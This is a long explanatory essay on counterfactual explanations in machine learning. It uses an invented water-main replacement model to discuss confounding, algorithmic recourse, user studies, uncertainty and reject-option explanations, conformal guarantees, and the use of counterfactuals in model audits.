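Different counterfactuals for one case can all be correct, because each is only a claim that one particular change would be enough to alter the decision. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a system that suggests where to take a friend. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing. It would pick the beach if the day were hot, and the cinema if the day were freezing or the friend preferred reading. So the suggestion would have been different if the day had been hotter, if it had been colder, or if the friend had preferred reading, even though the first two changes are opposites.

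Suggesting the mountains required both mild weather and an interest in climbing, so changing either one changes the suggestion. If the question had been why the system didn't suggest the cinema, hotter weather would no longer be an answer. Stating the target outcome precisely can therefore remove some apparent contradictions, but not all. Freiesleben notes that several counterfactuals can tie for closest.

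Freiesleben warns that a counterfactual slightly further away than the closest one may include a change that has no effect, such as an applicant's gender in a model that ignores it, and so wrongly suggest that the input mattered. Real past cases are prone to including such changes. The unflagged 50-year-old pipe from the register differs from the flagged one in age, pressure and break rate. If the analyst restores the break rate to 1.0, the probability is still only 0.397, so the difference in break rate wasn't needed to keep the pipe off the list. Restoring the age or the pressure instead would put it back on.

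When a display shows only one counterfactual, the operator doesn't learn which other changes would have worked or how close they came to being chosen. For the flagged pipe, the age change ranks ahead of the missing inspection by so little that a small gauge error can reverse the order. Whoever sets up the search can also steer the explanation away from an embarrassing input by locking it or giving it a small scale. A developer can also design a model so that its counterfactuals mislead an auditor.

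## When changing the input would not change the real risk

In the invented model, the flagged pipe would leave the replacement list if nobody had inspected it. This explanation would pass most of the checks an analyst can run on a computer. Running the model confirms it, a real register would hold plenty of uninspected pipes, and the pressure gauge would have to be reading almost 15 metres too low for the pipe to belong back on the list. But the explanation is not causally valid, because cancelling the inspection would lower the model's score from 0.50 to 0.27 and leave the real risk at 0.50.

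### Why uninspected pipes fail less often

Crews at the invented utility inspect a pipe when someone suspects a problem, for example because the road above it is damp. These suspicions are often right. Among 300 pipes with the same age, pressure and break rate as the flagged one, some have a leaking joint, which no field in the register records. Each pipe with a leaking joint has a 0.6 probability of failure and each of the others has 0.2, whether or not a crew has inspected it.

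| Pipes | Leaking joint | Sound joints | Expected failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 inspected | 75 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 200 not inspected | 35 | 165 | 54 | 0.27 |

The model has learned both failure rates correctly, so it predicts well. But the difference between the rates comes entirely from the leaking joints, which make both inspection and failure more likely. A leaking joint is therefore a confounder, or common cause, and inspections and failures are correlated although neither causes the other.

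If the utility cancelled all 100 inspections, it should still expect 104 failures. The model would score all 300 pipes at 0.27, which implies 81 failures, and would leave none of them on the list. In practice, more pipes could fail, because crews usually repair the leaking joints they find during inspections.

Some inputs are effects of the damage. A leak lowers the pressure in nearby homes and customers complain, so a model could reasonably use complaints to predict bursts. The counterfactual "With no complaints, this main would not be on the list" may be true of that model, but preventing complaints would not repair the leak. Other inputs are proxies for a cause that nobody measured. If one contractor laid its pipes on poor bedding, the contractor's name will predict failures, but changing the name in the register would not improve the bedding.

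In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the search methods that work with any model. They found that these methods have no basis in causal theory and concluded that the resulting explanations convey spurious correlations. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the link between pressure and failure in the pipe model may well be causal. But the search treats pressure and inspection alike, so the operator can't tell from the explanation which one to change to reduce the real risk.

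### Inputs that do not correspond to actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, set out four assumptions that make such explanations seem more useful than they are. They had loan applicants in mind, but each assumption has an equivalent for a utility:

- A change in an input corresponds to a clear action. "Half a break less a year" doesn't, because a utility could pursue it by relining the pipe, by lowering the pressure or by recording fewer breaks.
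- The spread of the training data is enough to compare changes in different inputs. The spread of pressures across the network doesn't show whether a cut of 10 metres needs a new valve or a new pumping station.
- One decision can be considered apart from others. A lower pressure may take the pipe off the list but leave too little water for fire hydrants.
- The model is stable over time, has only two outcomes, and is monotonic, which means that going further in the helpful direction never hurts. An engineer who cuts the pressure by 15 metres because the explanation says 10.2 relies on this.

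The first assumption causes the most trouble for operators. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and length of employment, and who tells an applicant to earn more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their length of employment resets to zero, so the higher income may not be enough. If they wait for a raise instead, they gain months of employment in the meantime and need a smaller raise than the one stated in the explanation. The stated change can therefore be too small or too large, depending on how the applicant makes it.

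How long a change takes also matters. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, and staying employed for six more months would also secure the loan, the applicant may as well wait.

Gaming means changing the input without doing what the decision maker had in mind. Barocas and colleagues treat it as a special case of the same mismatch. They argue that ruling it out, and accounting for inputs that move together, requires building the model from inputs that belong to the causal mechanism. Restricting the utility's pipe model in this way would make it less accurate. Without the inspection input, it could not tell the 300 pipes apart and would score each at 0.35. The 100 inspected pipes would drop off the list, although the utility should expect half of them to fail.

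### Searching for interventions instead

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use "recourse" to mean what a person can do to get a better decision. They argue that a counterfactual explanation shows people what inputs they would need, but not how to achieve them. They propose keeping the same model but searching for the smallest set of interventions, rather than the smallest change in the inputs, and calculating how each intervention would affect the other inputs.

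This calculation requires a structural causal model, with an equation for each quantity that the action would affect. Suppose that in the invented network each metre of pressure adds 0.05 to a pipe's break rate:

> break rate = 0.05 × (pressure − 50) + u

Here u stands for whatever else affects this pipe's breaks, such as corrosive soil, and averages zero across the network. The equation applies to pressures above 50 metres. To work out what would have happened to the flagged pipe at a lower pressure, an analyst follows three steps developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

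1. **Abduction:** use the facts of the case to work out the unobserved terms. The pipe has a break rate of 1.0 at 60 metres, so 1.0 = 0.5 + u, and u is 0.5.
2. **Action:** set the chosen quantity to its new value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Here the utility lowers the pressure by 5.1 metres, to 54.9.
3. **Prediction:** keep u as it was and recalculate everything that depends on the pressure. The break rate becomes 0.745, the log-odds −0.408 and the probability 0.399.

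The pipe therefore leaves the list after a pressure cut of 5.1 metres, half the 10.2 metres in the ordinary counterfactual. The ordinary search held the break rate at 1.0, as if lower pressure would not prevent any breaks. But the smaller cut works only once the recorded break rate has fallen. On the day after the cut, the recorded rate is still 1.0 and the score is 0.45. If the register averages breaks over ten years, the pipe could stay on the list for most of a decade.

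Abduction makes the answer specific to this pipe. An analyst who skipped it and used the average value of u would get a break rate of 0.245 and a probability of 0.31, which is too optimistic for a pipe in bad soil.

The same steps show why cancelling the inspection would not lower the pipe's risk. Given that a crew inspected the pipe, the probability that it has a leaking joint is 0.75. Cancelling the inspection doesn't alter the joint, so the risk stays at 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50. The model's 0.27 is the failure rate of pipes that nobody had reason to inspect. A pipe picked at random from the 300 has a different risk, 0.35, with or without an inspection.

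The size of the pressure cut needed depends heavily on whether the equations add pressure to a pipe's other weaknesses or multiply them by it. The flagged pipe has twice the average break rate for its pressure, so if pressure multiplies, each metre would add 0.1 to the pipe's rate, and a cut of 3.4 metres would be enough to take it off the list. Both versions give the same average break rate at every pressure, so an engineer who knew only the averages could not tell which was right. If the engineer cut the pressure by 3.4 metres and the additive version was right, the probability would settle at 0.43 and the pipe would stay on the list.

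Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They suggest choosing actions that would probably work across the range of equations that fit the data. For the flagged pipe, that would favour a cut of 5.1 metres or more.

### Improving the score or improving the pipe

Searching for interventions does not by itself solve the inspection problem. Cancelling an inspection is a real action with a predictable effect on the model's inputs, and it takes the pipe off the list. If the target is still the model's output, the search will recommend cancelling the inspection.

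König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore add a requirement, which is that a recommended action must improve the real outcome as well as the prediction. The two can come apart in either direction, as these options for the flagged pipe show:

| Action | Score | Real risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the inspection | Falls to 0.27 | Stays at 0.50 |
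| Stop recording breaks | Falls towards 0.31 over the years | Stays at 0.50 |
| Lower the pressure by 5.1 m | Falls to 0.45, later to 0.40 | Falls, probably sooner than the score |
| Repair any leaking joint | Stays at 0.50 | Falls to 0.20 |

The entry for pressure is correct only if the model's weight on pressure is causal. If the utility runs high pressures mainly in hilly districts with unstable ground, part of that weight reflects the effect of the ground, and lowering the pressure will reduce the real risk by less than the entry shows.

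Repairing the joint is by far the best option, but no search over the model's inputs could find it, because the model has no input for joints. An engineer who judged actions by their effect on the score would reject the repair.

An action that improves only the score is also likely to stop working when the utility retrains the model. If crews picked pipes to inspect at random instead of on suspicion, inspected and uninspected pipes would fail equally often, and a retrained model would give inspection no weight. In later work, König and colleagues recommend actions that are likely to improve the real state, and no longer aim to satisfy one particular model. They then want the decision system to recognise the improvement. For the utility, that would mean adding a field for joint repairs and training the model to use it.

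### Whether people take the explanation as causal

This matters mainly when readers don't realize that an explanation describes only the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people realize this. In their first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland advised an imaginary friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual for each of nine factors, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

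Tešić and Hahn chose factors that plausibly cause a high salary (such as an advanced degree), factors that result from one (such as renting a penthouse) and factors that are irrelevant (such as the office plant). Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and on how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his pay.

People who saw the counterfactuals gave higher recommendation ratings than both other groups (p < 0.001 for each comparison, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). They did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the AI's prediction (p = 0.36). So the counterfactuals made people more willing to act on a factor without making them think it was more informative. The overall effect was small, with the groups accounting for roughly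 3% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.03). The groups did not differ significantly on the advanced degree and the employment sector, which the control group already rated highly.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people in six groups, half of which also read a warning about the difference between correlation and causation. People in the explanation group read that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what actually causes a higher salary. The warning lowered the recommendation ratings of people who saw counterfactuals (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

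The note did not bring the ratings back to the level given by people who had heard nothing about an AI system. The prediction alone also seems to have raised the ratings in this experiment, and adding the note to it made no significant difference. A utility could print a similar note under every explanation at almost no cost, but it should probably expect only a partial correction.

The participants were lay people whose advice had no consequences, and nobody has run the experiment with operators. An engineer who knows why crews inspect pipes is unlikely to cancel an inspection because of an explanation on a screen. But Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar fields, because it appeared for factors that people thought had little to do with salary. Engineers might show the effect for an input such as a vendor's composite soil index, whose relation to bursts is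 hard to judge from experience.

### What each remedy has to assume

A utility can use a causal graph, a Bayesian network or a simulator to estimate how an action would change the real risk. Each relies on a different assumption in place of the missing causal knowledge.

**A causal graph** shows which quantities cause which, without the equations. If the register recorded leaking joints, an analyst could see from the graph that joints affect both inspections and failures. The analyst would then compare inspected and uninspected pipes separately for each kind of joint, average the results, and find that inspection makes no difference to failures. This works only if the graph includes every important common cause and someone has recorded them all. The invented utility has no record of joints, so it could not do this calculation even with the right graph.

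The choice of outcome matters just as much. *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing* (Trilla and Mijatovic, 2024) describes a prototype that the train manufacturer Alstom built from written records of past faults. Its graph treats the subsystem, such as the suspension, as a common cause of the root cause, the reported problem and the repair, and the calculation adjusts for it. But the prototype predicts which repair staff would record for a problem, and the graph has no variable for whether the repair worked. Even a perfect adjustment could not show that a repair would prevent the next failure.

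A **Bayesian network** adds to the graph the probability of each value given its causes. Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022), in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, used one with 23 variables to study a 2018 gas explosion that killed one person in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin. A drilling company had struck a gas main. It had not given the legally required notice of digging, and had relied on marks that a locating service made for another contractor a month earlier. The company later blamed the marks, but nobody could establish whether they were wrong.

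The researchers followed Pearl's three steps by duplicating part of the network to represent the alternative course of events. The original and the duplicate share the same background conditions, so anything learned about those conditions from the accident applies to both. The table gives the probability of hitting the main in each alternative.

| What would have been different | Probability of a hit |
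| --- | --- |
| Notice given | 10.4% |
| Marks definitely wrong, no notice | 68.0% |
| Marks definitely wrong, notice given | 11.9% |
| Marks definitely wrong, no notice, but test holes dug and clearance kept | 60.8% |

Official investigators named the missing notice as the root cause, and these results support that finding. The results also suggest that careful digging would have helped little if the marks were wrong, which a search for a single cause would have missed. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues compare the 10.4% with 25.8%, the network's forecast for a dig under the actual conditions. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the 10.4% takes into account that the drillers hit the main.

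All these numbers depend on the causal model's arrows and probabilities, which came from experts and past data. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues warn that an inaccurate causal model can leave out mechanisms or background conditions and so give a wrong estimate of what would have happened.

A simulator can replay one situation under several actions. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) did this for cascading failures, in which the loss of one line overloads others until much of the grid goes down. They saved 2,860 states of a simulated grid shortly after an outage and ran each one forward under different actions, such as reconnecting a line, shifting generation or doing nothing, which gave 22,880 branches. Branches from one state share the same grid and future demand, so only the action can explain a difference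 between them. The simulator holds the complete state, so no unobserved terms have to be worked out.

Liu and Tian trained a graph network on these branches so that a controller could compare actions without running the simulator each time. The grid collapsed in 53.3% of 90 test episodes with no action, 12.2% with this controller, and 11.1% with a controller that used the simulator itself.

The network could choose the right action even when its predictions were inaccurate. In one episode, the most heavily loaded line carried about 1.8 times its limit. The network predicted a maximum loading of 1.731 after reconnecting a certain line and 1.774 after doing nothing, while the simulator gave 0.870 and 1.762. The network correctly chose to reconnect the line, but an operator reading its predictions would have expected a 73% overload to remain, when in fact reconnecting the line ended the overload.

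The approach depends on the simulator modelling the grid accurately. Liu and Tian tested it on a single network with 14 substations, without measurement errors or communication delays. A water utility with a good hydraulic model could use the same method, simulating the same starting state with a valve open and with it closed to see how pressures would change. Bursts are harder to simulate because they depend on corrosion and ground movement, which nobody measures for each pipe.

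### A maintenance system that only replaces the input

A tool described in causal terms may not perform a causal calculation. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes a system that lets operators ask a large language model about a machine. For questions such as "what if we had done maintenance?", the language model relies on a component called a causal simulator. This component is a logistic regression, like the invented pipe model, and estimates the probability of failure from sensor summaries, error counts, the machine's age and the hours since its last maintenance. To answer the question, it sets the hours to zero and recalculates, just as an ordinary counterfactual explanation would.

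In the worked example, a component failed 477 hours after its last maintenance. Changing the 477 hours to 0 lowered the estimated probability of failure from 1.000 to 0.000. The counterfactual kept the voltage, vibration and pressure readings from the day before the failure, although maintenance that removed the fault would presumably have changed some of them. Recently maintained machines may also fail less often for other reasons, such as having newer parts throughout.

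The system gave this answer a confidence of 1.0. It calculates confidence only from the distance between the original probability and 0.5, so any proposed action on this machine would get 1.0, however little anyone knew about its effect. The component also silently ignores inputs it doesn't recognise. If an operator asked about an action that changes one of those inputs, the calculation would show no change in risk, again with a confidence of 1.0.

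Shyalika and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the outputs surrogate estimates rather than proven causal effects, and write that the method ignores hidden common causes. A reader who sees only the headline results could still be misled. The system's "counterfactual accuracy" was 0.88 with one language model and 0.91 with another, compared with about 0.45 for language models without the component. An answer counted as correct if it gave the same direction of change as the regression, so these figures measure how reliably the language model reproduces the regression's answer. To find out whether maintenance would have prevented the failures, someone would have to compare similar machines that did and did not receive it.

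### An explanation of the model need not be advice

A defender of ordinary counterfactual explanations can reply that such explanations, as Wachter and colleagues define them, describe only the model. On this view, "not inspected" is a good explanation because it is true and points the engineer to the inspection record, which may be a clue to a faulty model.

The reply is convincing when the engineer is checking the model. A search that could change only causal inputs would hide that the score depends on inspections, and the engineer is the person best placed to question that dependence. König and colleagues also distinguish auditing a model from recommending an action, and they apply their extra requirement only to recommendations.

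The argument that a counterfactual only describes the system is much less convincing when the counterfactual appears next to a button for approving work. The operator has to do something about the pipe, and Tešić and Hahn's results suggest that some readers will take the counterfactual as a hint about what to do. Even Wachter and colleagues went beyond describing the system. They suggested calculating a change in income together with the career change behind it, so that the counterfactual represents a realistic possible world.

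Wording can reduce the confusion between a pipe's score and its real risk. "The model would have scored this pipe at 0.27 without an inspection on record" is harder to misread than "this pipe would not be at risk if nobody had inspected it". A utility could also use separate screens for checking the model and choosing work. The first would let users change every input, including the pipe's age and inspection record. The second would list the jobs that crews can do and the evidence for how each one affects the real risk, though many would have to be marked "effect unknown".

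## Which model limitations a counterfactual shows and which it hides

An engineer using a screen for checking the model can change any input and search for changes that would produce any outcome. How much this reveals depends on what is wrong with the model, because the search can only vary the model's inputs and read its outputs.

| Limitation | What an ordinary counterfactual shows |
| --- | --- |
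| Reliance on a proxy | The proxy, if the search happens to change it |
| Wrong input data | The wrong value, if the search changes it and someone then checks the record |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Usually nothing |
| Too few examples | Nothing |
| Missing input | Nothing |
| Event type the system never learned | Only what separates the types it did learn |
| Changed conditions | Nothing, unless someone compares explanations over time |
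| Simplified picture of the network | Nothing, because the search uses the same picture |

### Proxies

In the invented pipe model, the inspection record is a proxy for leaking joints. The closest counterfactual for the flagged pipe makes the pipe 13.6 years younger, so an engineer who reads that counterfactual learns nothing about the inspection record.

The result is different for a pipe that is not on the list. An uninspected pipe with the same age, pressure and break rate scores 0.27. To be listed, it would have to be 19.9 years older (a scaled distance of 1.33), have 14.9 metres more pressure (1.86) or have an inspection on record (1.00). The closest counterfactual is therefore "this pipe would be on the list if a crew had inspected it", which an engineer should find odd. A display that explains only the listed pipes would never show this counterfactual, so an auditor should also ask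 about pipes that the model left off.

Which input a counterfactual shows also depends on the search method. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that methods can give widely different results, particularly when they optimise for different qualities. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying explanations that ten algorithms returned for one credit application. Someone could abuse that choice, but the paper points out that the variety can help data scientists debug their own company's model. Each extra method gives them another chance of finding a proxy.

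### Closeness to the boundary and the chance of error

The size of the change shows how close the decision was, which is easy to mistake for how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose the utility asks about two inspected pipes:

| | Pipe A | Pipe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 60 years | 30 years |
| Pressure | 60 m | 82.5 m |
| Break rate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Closest counterfactual | 13.6 years younger | 13.6 years younger |
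| Similar past pipes | 400 | 4 |
| Failures among them | 200 | 2 |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 45–55% | 7–93% |

The explanations are identical because each year of age changes the log-odds by the same amount for every pipe. But the whole interval for pipe A lies above the cut-off of 0.40, so the records support putting it on the list, even though nobody can say whether it will fail. The interval for pipe B is so wide that we can't tell from the records whether it belongs on the list.

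The interval for pipe B may overstate the uncertainty because it uses only the four similar pipes, whereas the model also draws on how age and pressure relate to failures in the rest of the network. If those relations hold everywhere, the score of 0.50 has more support than those four pipes alone provide. However, that assumption is hardest to check for unfamiliar pipes.

A large change can mislead too. Suppose a 20-year-old main with no breaks and no inspection runs at 200 metres of pressure, twice the highest value in the register. The model gives it a probability of 0.93. If its age is held fixed, the pressure would have to fall by 75.2 metres to take it off the list. A change that large makes the decision look safe, but the model has extended a straight line far beyond its data.

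### Explaining the uncertainty

A counterfactual search can target the model's uncertainty instead of its decision. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest realistic change to a case that would make the model certain about it. They use Bayesian neural networks, which keep many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of one. This separates two kinds of uncertainty. If the settings give different predictions for a case, the model lacks data, as with pipe B. If they all predict that the outcome could go either way, similar cases have mixed outcomes, as with pipe A, and collecting more records of the same kind won't help.

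Their method, CLUE, runs a gradient search over the numbers z that a generative model turns into a case x(z). Starting from the numbers that best reproduce the factual case x₀, it minimises

> uncertainty about x(z) + distance between x(z) and x₀

For tabular data, the display highlights a numerical input only if it changes by at least 15 percentile points of the training data. For pipe B, the display might show that the model would have had enough data if the pressure had been 64 metres. The engineer would then know that this pipe is unusual because of its pressure.

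A search like this could make the network certain without removing the true uncertainty. To test for this, Antorán and colleagues generated artificial data from a second generative model, so that they knew the true uncertainty of every case. They compared CLUE with a single step along the gradient and with a method that replaces some inputs with their expected values. On images with 784 inputs, CLUE struck the best balance between removing uncertainty and keeping the change small. On exam data with only four inputs, the replacement method did better, so CLUE looks more promising for a network of sensors than for a short pipe register. In another comparison, which scored how well the results fitted the data, the paper claims that CLUE did best in eight of ten tests, but its table shows six wins and a tie.

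In a test of CLUE, machine-learning graduate students, ten for each version, saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be uncertain about a new case. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain case, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from the gradient step. So CLUE's explanations helped people with technical training predict when the model would be uncertain, which is a different skill from spotting its mistakes.

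CLUE also depends on the quality of its generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one, the explanations included unnecessary changes to features that the generative model couldn't reproduce. No explanation of uncertainty will expose a model that is confidently wrong. The pipe model's data include many inspected pipes, so its reliance on inspections wouldn't make its predictions unusually uncertain.

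### Explaining a refusal to decide

Some systems decline to give an output when their certainty is too low. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, compute the smallest change that would have made such a system answer. Their classifiers store a few typical cases, called prototypes, and give each new case the label of the nearest one. One of their measures of certainty is

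> certainty = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Here d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. If these are 4 and 6, the certainty is 0.20, because the case lies between two labels. If they are 100 and 110, it is 0.05, because the case is far from every prototype. With a threshold of 0.30, the system rejects both cases. The certainty alone doesn't distinguish an ambiguous case from an unfamiliar one, but the counterfactual can help, since a very unfamiliar case will usually need a much larger change.

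To test whether the explanations find the cause of a refusal, Artelt and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the inputs in four medical and chemical datasets. They kept the cases that the system had accepted before the noise and refused afterwards, then counted how many of the disturbed inputs the counterfactual changed. They measured the length of the explanations separately. The ranges cover the four datasets:

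| Measure of certainty | Disturbed inputs found | Share of all inputs changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative distance to prototypes | 96–100% | 24–44% |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 45–72% | 12–22% |
| Estimated probability | 75–100% | 70–97% |

Only the top row is impressive. An explanation that changes nearly every input will include the noisy ones whatever caused the refusal, so the high scores for estimated probability mean little. The explanations based on the decision boundary change too few inputs. On the breast cancer data, the noise affected nine inputs, but these explanations typically changed only about four.

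A version that can be used with any model worked less well. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) samples cases around the refused one, records which the system also refuses, and fits a small decision tree to the results. Counterfactuals computed on the tree found only 4–50% of the disturbed inputs, while importance scores from the same tree found 18–58%. The counterfactuals usually changed about one input, so they had little chance of finding several disturbed inputs.

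Refusing to label an event is one of the few defences a water network's monitoring system has against event types it never learned. Artelt and colleagues include pump faults, abnormal consumption and stuck valves among these types. If a leak detector refused to label a stuck valve, the counterfactual would show which readings kept the event from looking like a leak or a sensor fault, but not that a stuck valve was the cause. The system would also have to detect that the event was unusual. If a stuck valve's readings closely resembled a leak's, the system would label it a leak.

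### "Even if" explanations

An engineer who suspects an error in the records may want to know whether correcting it would change the decision. For pipe A, a useful answer is "this pipe would still be on the list if its break rate were 0.5 instead of 1.0". The score would then be 0.401, just above the cut-off, so the engineer can put off checking the old work orders. Such explanations, called semifactuals, describe a large change that would not alter the decision.

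*Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) uses semifactual explanations to explain why a system refuses to make a prediction. Its search favours changes that are large, alter few inputs and keep the system's certainty low enough that it still refuses. It also requires that certainty not fall, so that the change doesn't merely make the case stranger. To find several explanations, the search runs again with a penalty on inputs it has already used. In tests on four datasets, each explanation changed about one input. At least 80% of explanations met the requirements on most combinations of model and data, but only 40% did on the worst.

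Artelt and Hammer warn that "even if" explanations can also be used to persuade people that nothing would change the result. A utility could truthfully tell residents that their street would stay off the replacement list even if it had one more break, without mentioning that two more would put it on the list. Showing the nearest counterfactual beside each "even if" statement would make this harder.

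"Even if" statements can also mislead when the model isn't monotonic. A pipe may stay on the list after a pressure cut of 10 metres but leave it after a cut of 6. The statement about 10 metres would be true, but an engineer would be wrong to assume it holds for smaller cuts.

### Counterfactuals with a statistical guarantee

Another remedy is to accept only counterfactuals for which past outcomes support the target outcome. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which turns a model's score into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

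The analyst uses past records that the model was not trained on to measure how badly the model's score fits each real outcome. For the pipe model, the misfit can be the log-odds that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. If this is 1.0 or less for 90% of the records, the set for a new pipe contains every outcome whose misfit would be 1.0 or less. A pipe with log-odds between −1.0 and 1.0 gets both "fails" and "doesn't fail", so the result is inconclusive. The flagged pipe would have to be 33.4 years younger, instead of 13.6, to get only "doesn't fail".

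The 90% in this simple version is an average over cases that arise in the same way as the past records, so it may not hold for a search, which chooses its own cases and can land where there are no records. Bilkhoo and colleagues therefore calculate the limit on the misfit for each neighbourhood, using only nearby records. Their local formula needs at least nine records close to the counterfactual for a 90% guarantee. With fewer, the set always contains both outcomes and the search has to look elsewhere. A faster version divides the records into small boxes in advance and stores one limit for each.

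The faster version was tested on four public datasets about income, housing and credit. On the housing data, with a neural network, its counterfactuals scored 0.72 for plausibility, compared with 0.38 for the plain closest counterfactual, but they changed the inputs about ten times as much. These figures are for the neighbourhood size that gave the most plausible results. The explanations were often less sensitive to small changes in the inputs, but on one credit dataset with a random forest they were about three times as sensitive.

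Nobody knows the true outcome of an invented case, so Bilkhoo and colleagues checked the guarantee on the nearest real test cases that would have qualified as counterfactuals. The simple version missed its target. The local version met it or came close when neighbourhoods were small, but did worse as they grew. At the 99% level with small neighbourhoods, no test case qualified. The method also requires the utility to hold back some records from training (Bilkhoo and colleagues held back 20%), and records of failures may already be scarce.

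The guarantee applies to the counterfactual, not to the engineer's original pipe. Pipe B's counterfactual could be in a well-recorded part of the network even though Pipe B's own score is based on four similar pipes. The guarantee also describes pipes that already have the stated values, so it doesn't show that cancelling an inspection would reduce the risk. To decide whether to trust the original score, a utility should compute the set for the original pipe, which doesn't require a counterfactual search.

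### Patterns across many cases

Some faults become visible only when someone counts how often the same counterfactual appears across many decisions. Suppose the utility computes the closest counterfactual for each of 600 flagged mains. For 90 of the 120 mains in one district, the closest counterfactual is "it would not be flagged in another district", compared with only 5 of the 480 mains elsewhere. An engineer who saw just one of these explanations might blame the soil, but the count is a good reason to ask how that district records its repairs.

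*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE in this direction. It describes how to search for sets of explanations for one case, and proposes a separate method, GLAM-CLUE, that produces a summary practitioners can use in an audit. A utility could use such a summary to decide which kinds of pipe need more records.

Amgoud and Cooper proved that a single explanation covering all cases with the same decision may not exist. Counts are less tidy but always available, and a utility can repeat them after each retraining. They still depend on the scales and on which inputs are locked, so a proxy that the search can't change will be missing from every count.

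### Counterfactuals as a way to find faulty models

Two advantages of counterfactuals in an audit are that they need only the model's outputs and that a search can turn up an input nobody thought to test. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) gives a theoretical analysis of an auditor who sends cases to a data scientist and gets back decisions and explanations, to find out whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature. It finds counterfactuals "extremely helpful" for this with linear classifiers.

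In the pipe model, the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance makes the pipe 7.6 years younger and lowers its pressure by 2.9 metres and its break rate by 0.08. Dividing each change by the square of its scale gives roughly the ratio of the model's weights, 0.03 to 0.04 to 0.8. An auditor who knew the scales could read the relative weights of all three inputs from this one explanation. If distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes, as is usual, the counterfactual changes only the age. Short explanations like this suit an operator but are worse for an auditor, who learns nothing about the other two inputs.

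There are also a few real examples. The law-school counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues exposed a dependence on race, though many auditors would have tried that input first. The search by Alabdallah and colleagues pointed to the machines' supplier, and a maintenance engineer would want to know whether that supplier makes worse machines or just sells to harsher sites. None of the infrastructure studies described so far reports that a counterfactual led anyone to a fault in a model.

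Counterfactuals can hide a model's limitations because most of them describe only one case. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalise from such explanations to other, possibly unrelated cases, and may become overconfident. An engineer who reads "13.6 years younger" for several listed pipes may well conclude that the model has learned that old pipes break. That is true and matches what engineers already believe, so it gives them no reason to ask about inspections. A faulty model can reassure its users in this way without anyone intending it. Deliberate selection can make the problem worse. Barocas and colleagues argue that explanations highlighting a few inputs give the decision maker unchecked power to choose which ones.

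An auditor may also need to suspect a fault before an explanation can reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading signals in training data and confirmed that their models relied on them. They then tested feature attribution, rankings of influential training cases, and a concept-based method. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution sometimes also pointed to a signal that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals.

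Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals. A pipe register is also an easier setting than an image, because an engineer can recognise and question a named field such as "inspected". Readings from dozens of pressure sensors are closer to the harder setting, because a misleading signal might be a slight shift across many sensors that no one would notice in a list of changes.

Counterfactuals seem better at confirming a suspected fault than at showing that a model has none. An engineer who suspects that a score depends on the inspection record can find out by changing that input and running the model once more. Twenty explanations that never mention the record are only weak evidence that the score doesn't depend on it.

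*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts should verify a system's outputs against real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards, though it accepts that explanation tools help with debugging. Asemota's *Improving the Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* combines the two approaches by advising companies to compare counterfactuals' recommendations with observed data.

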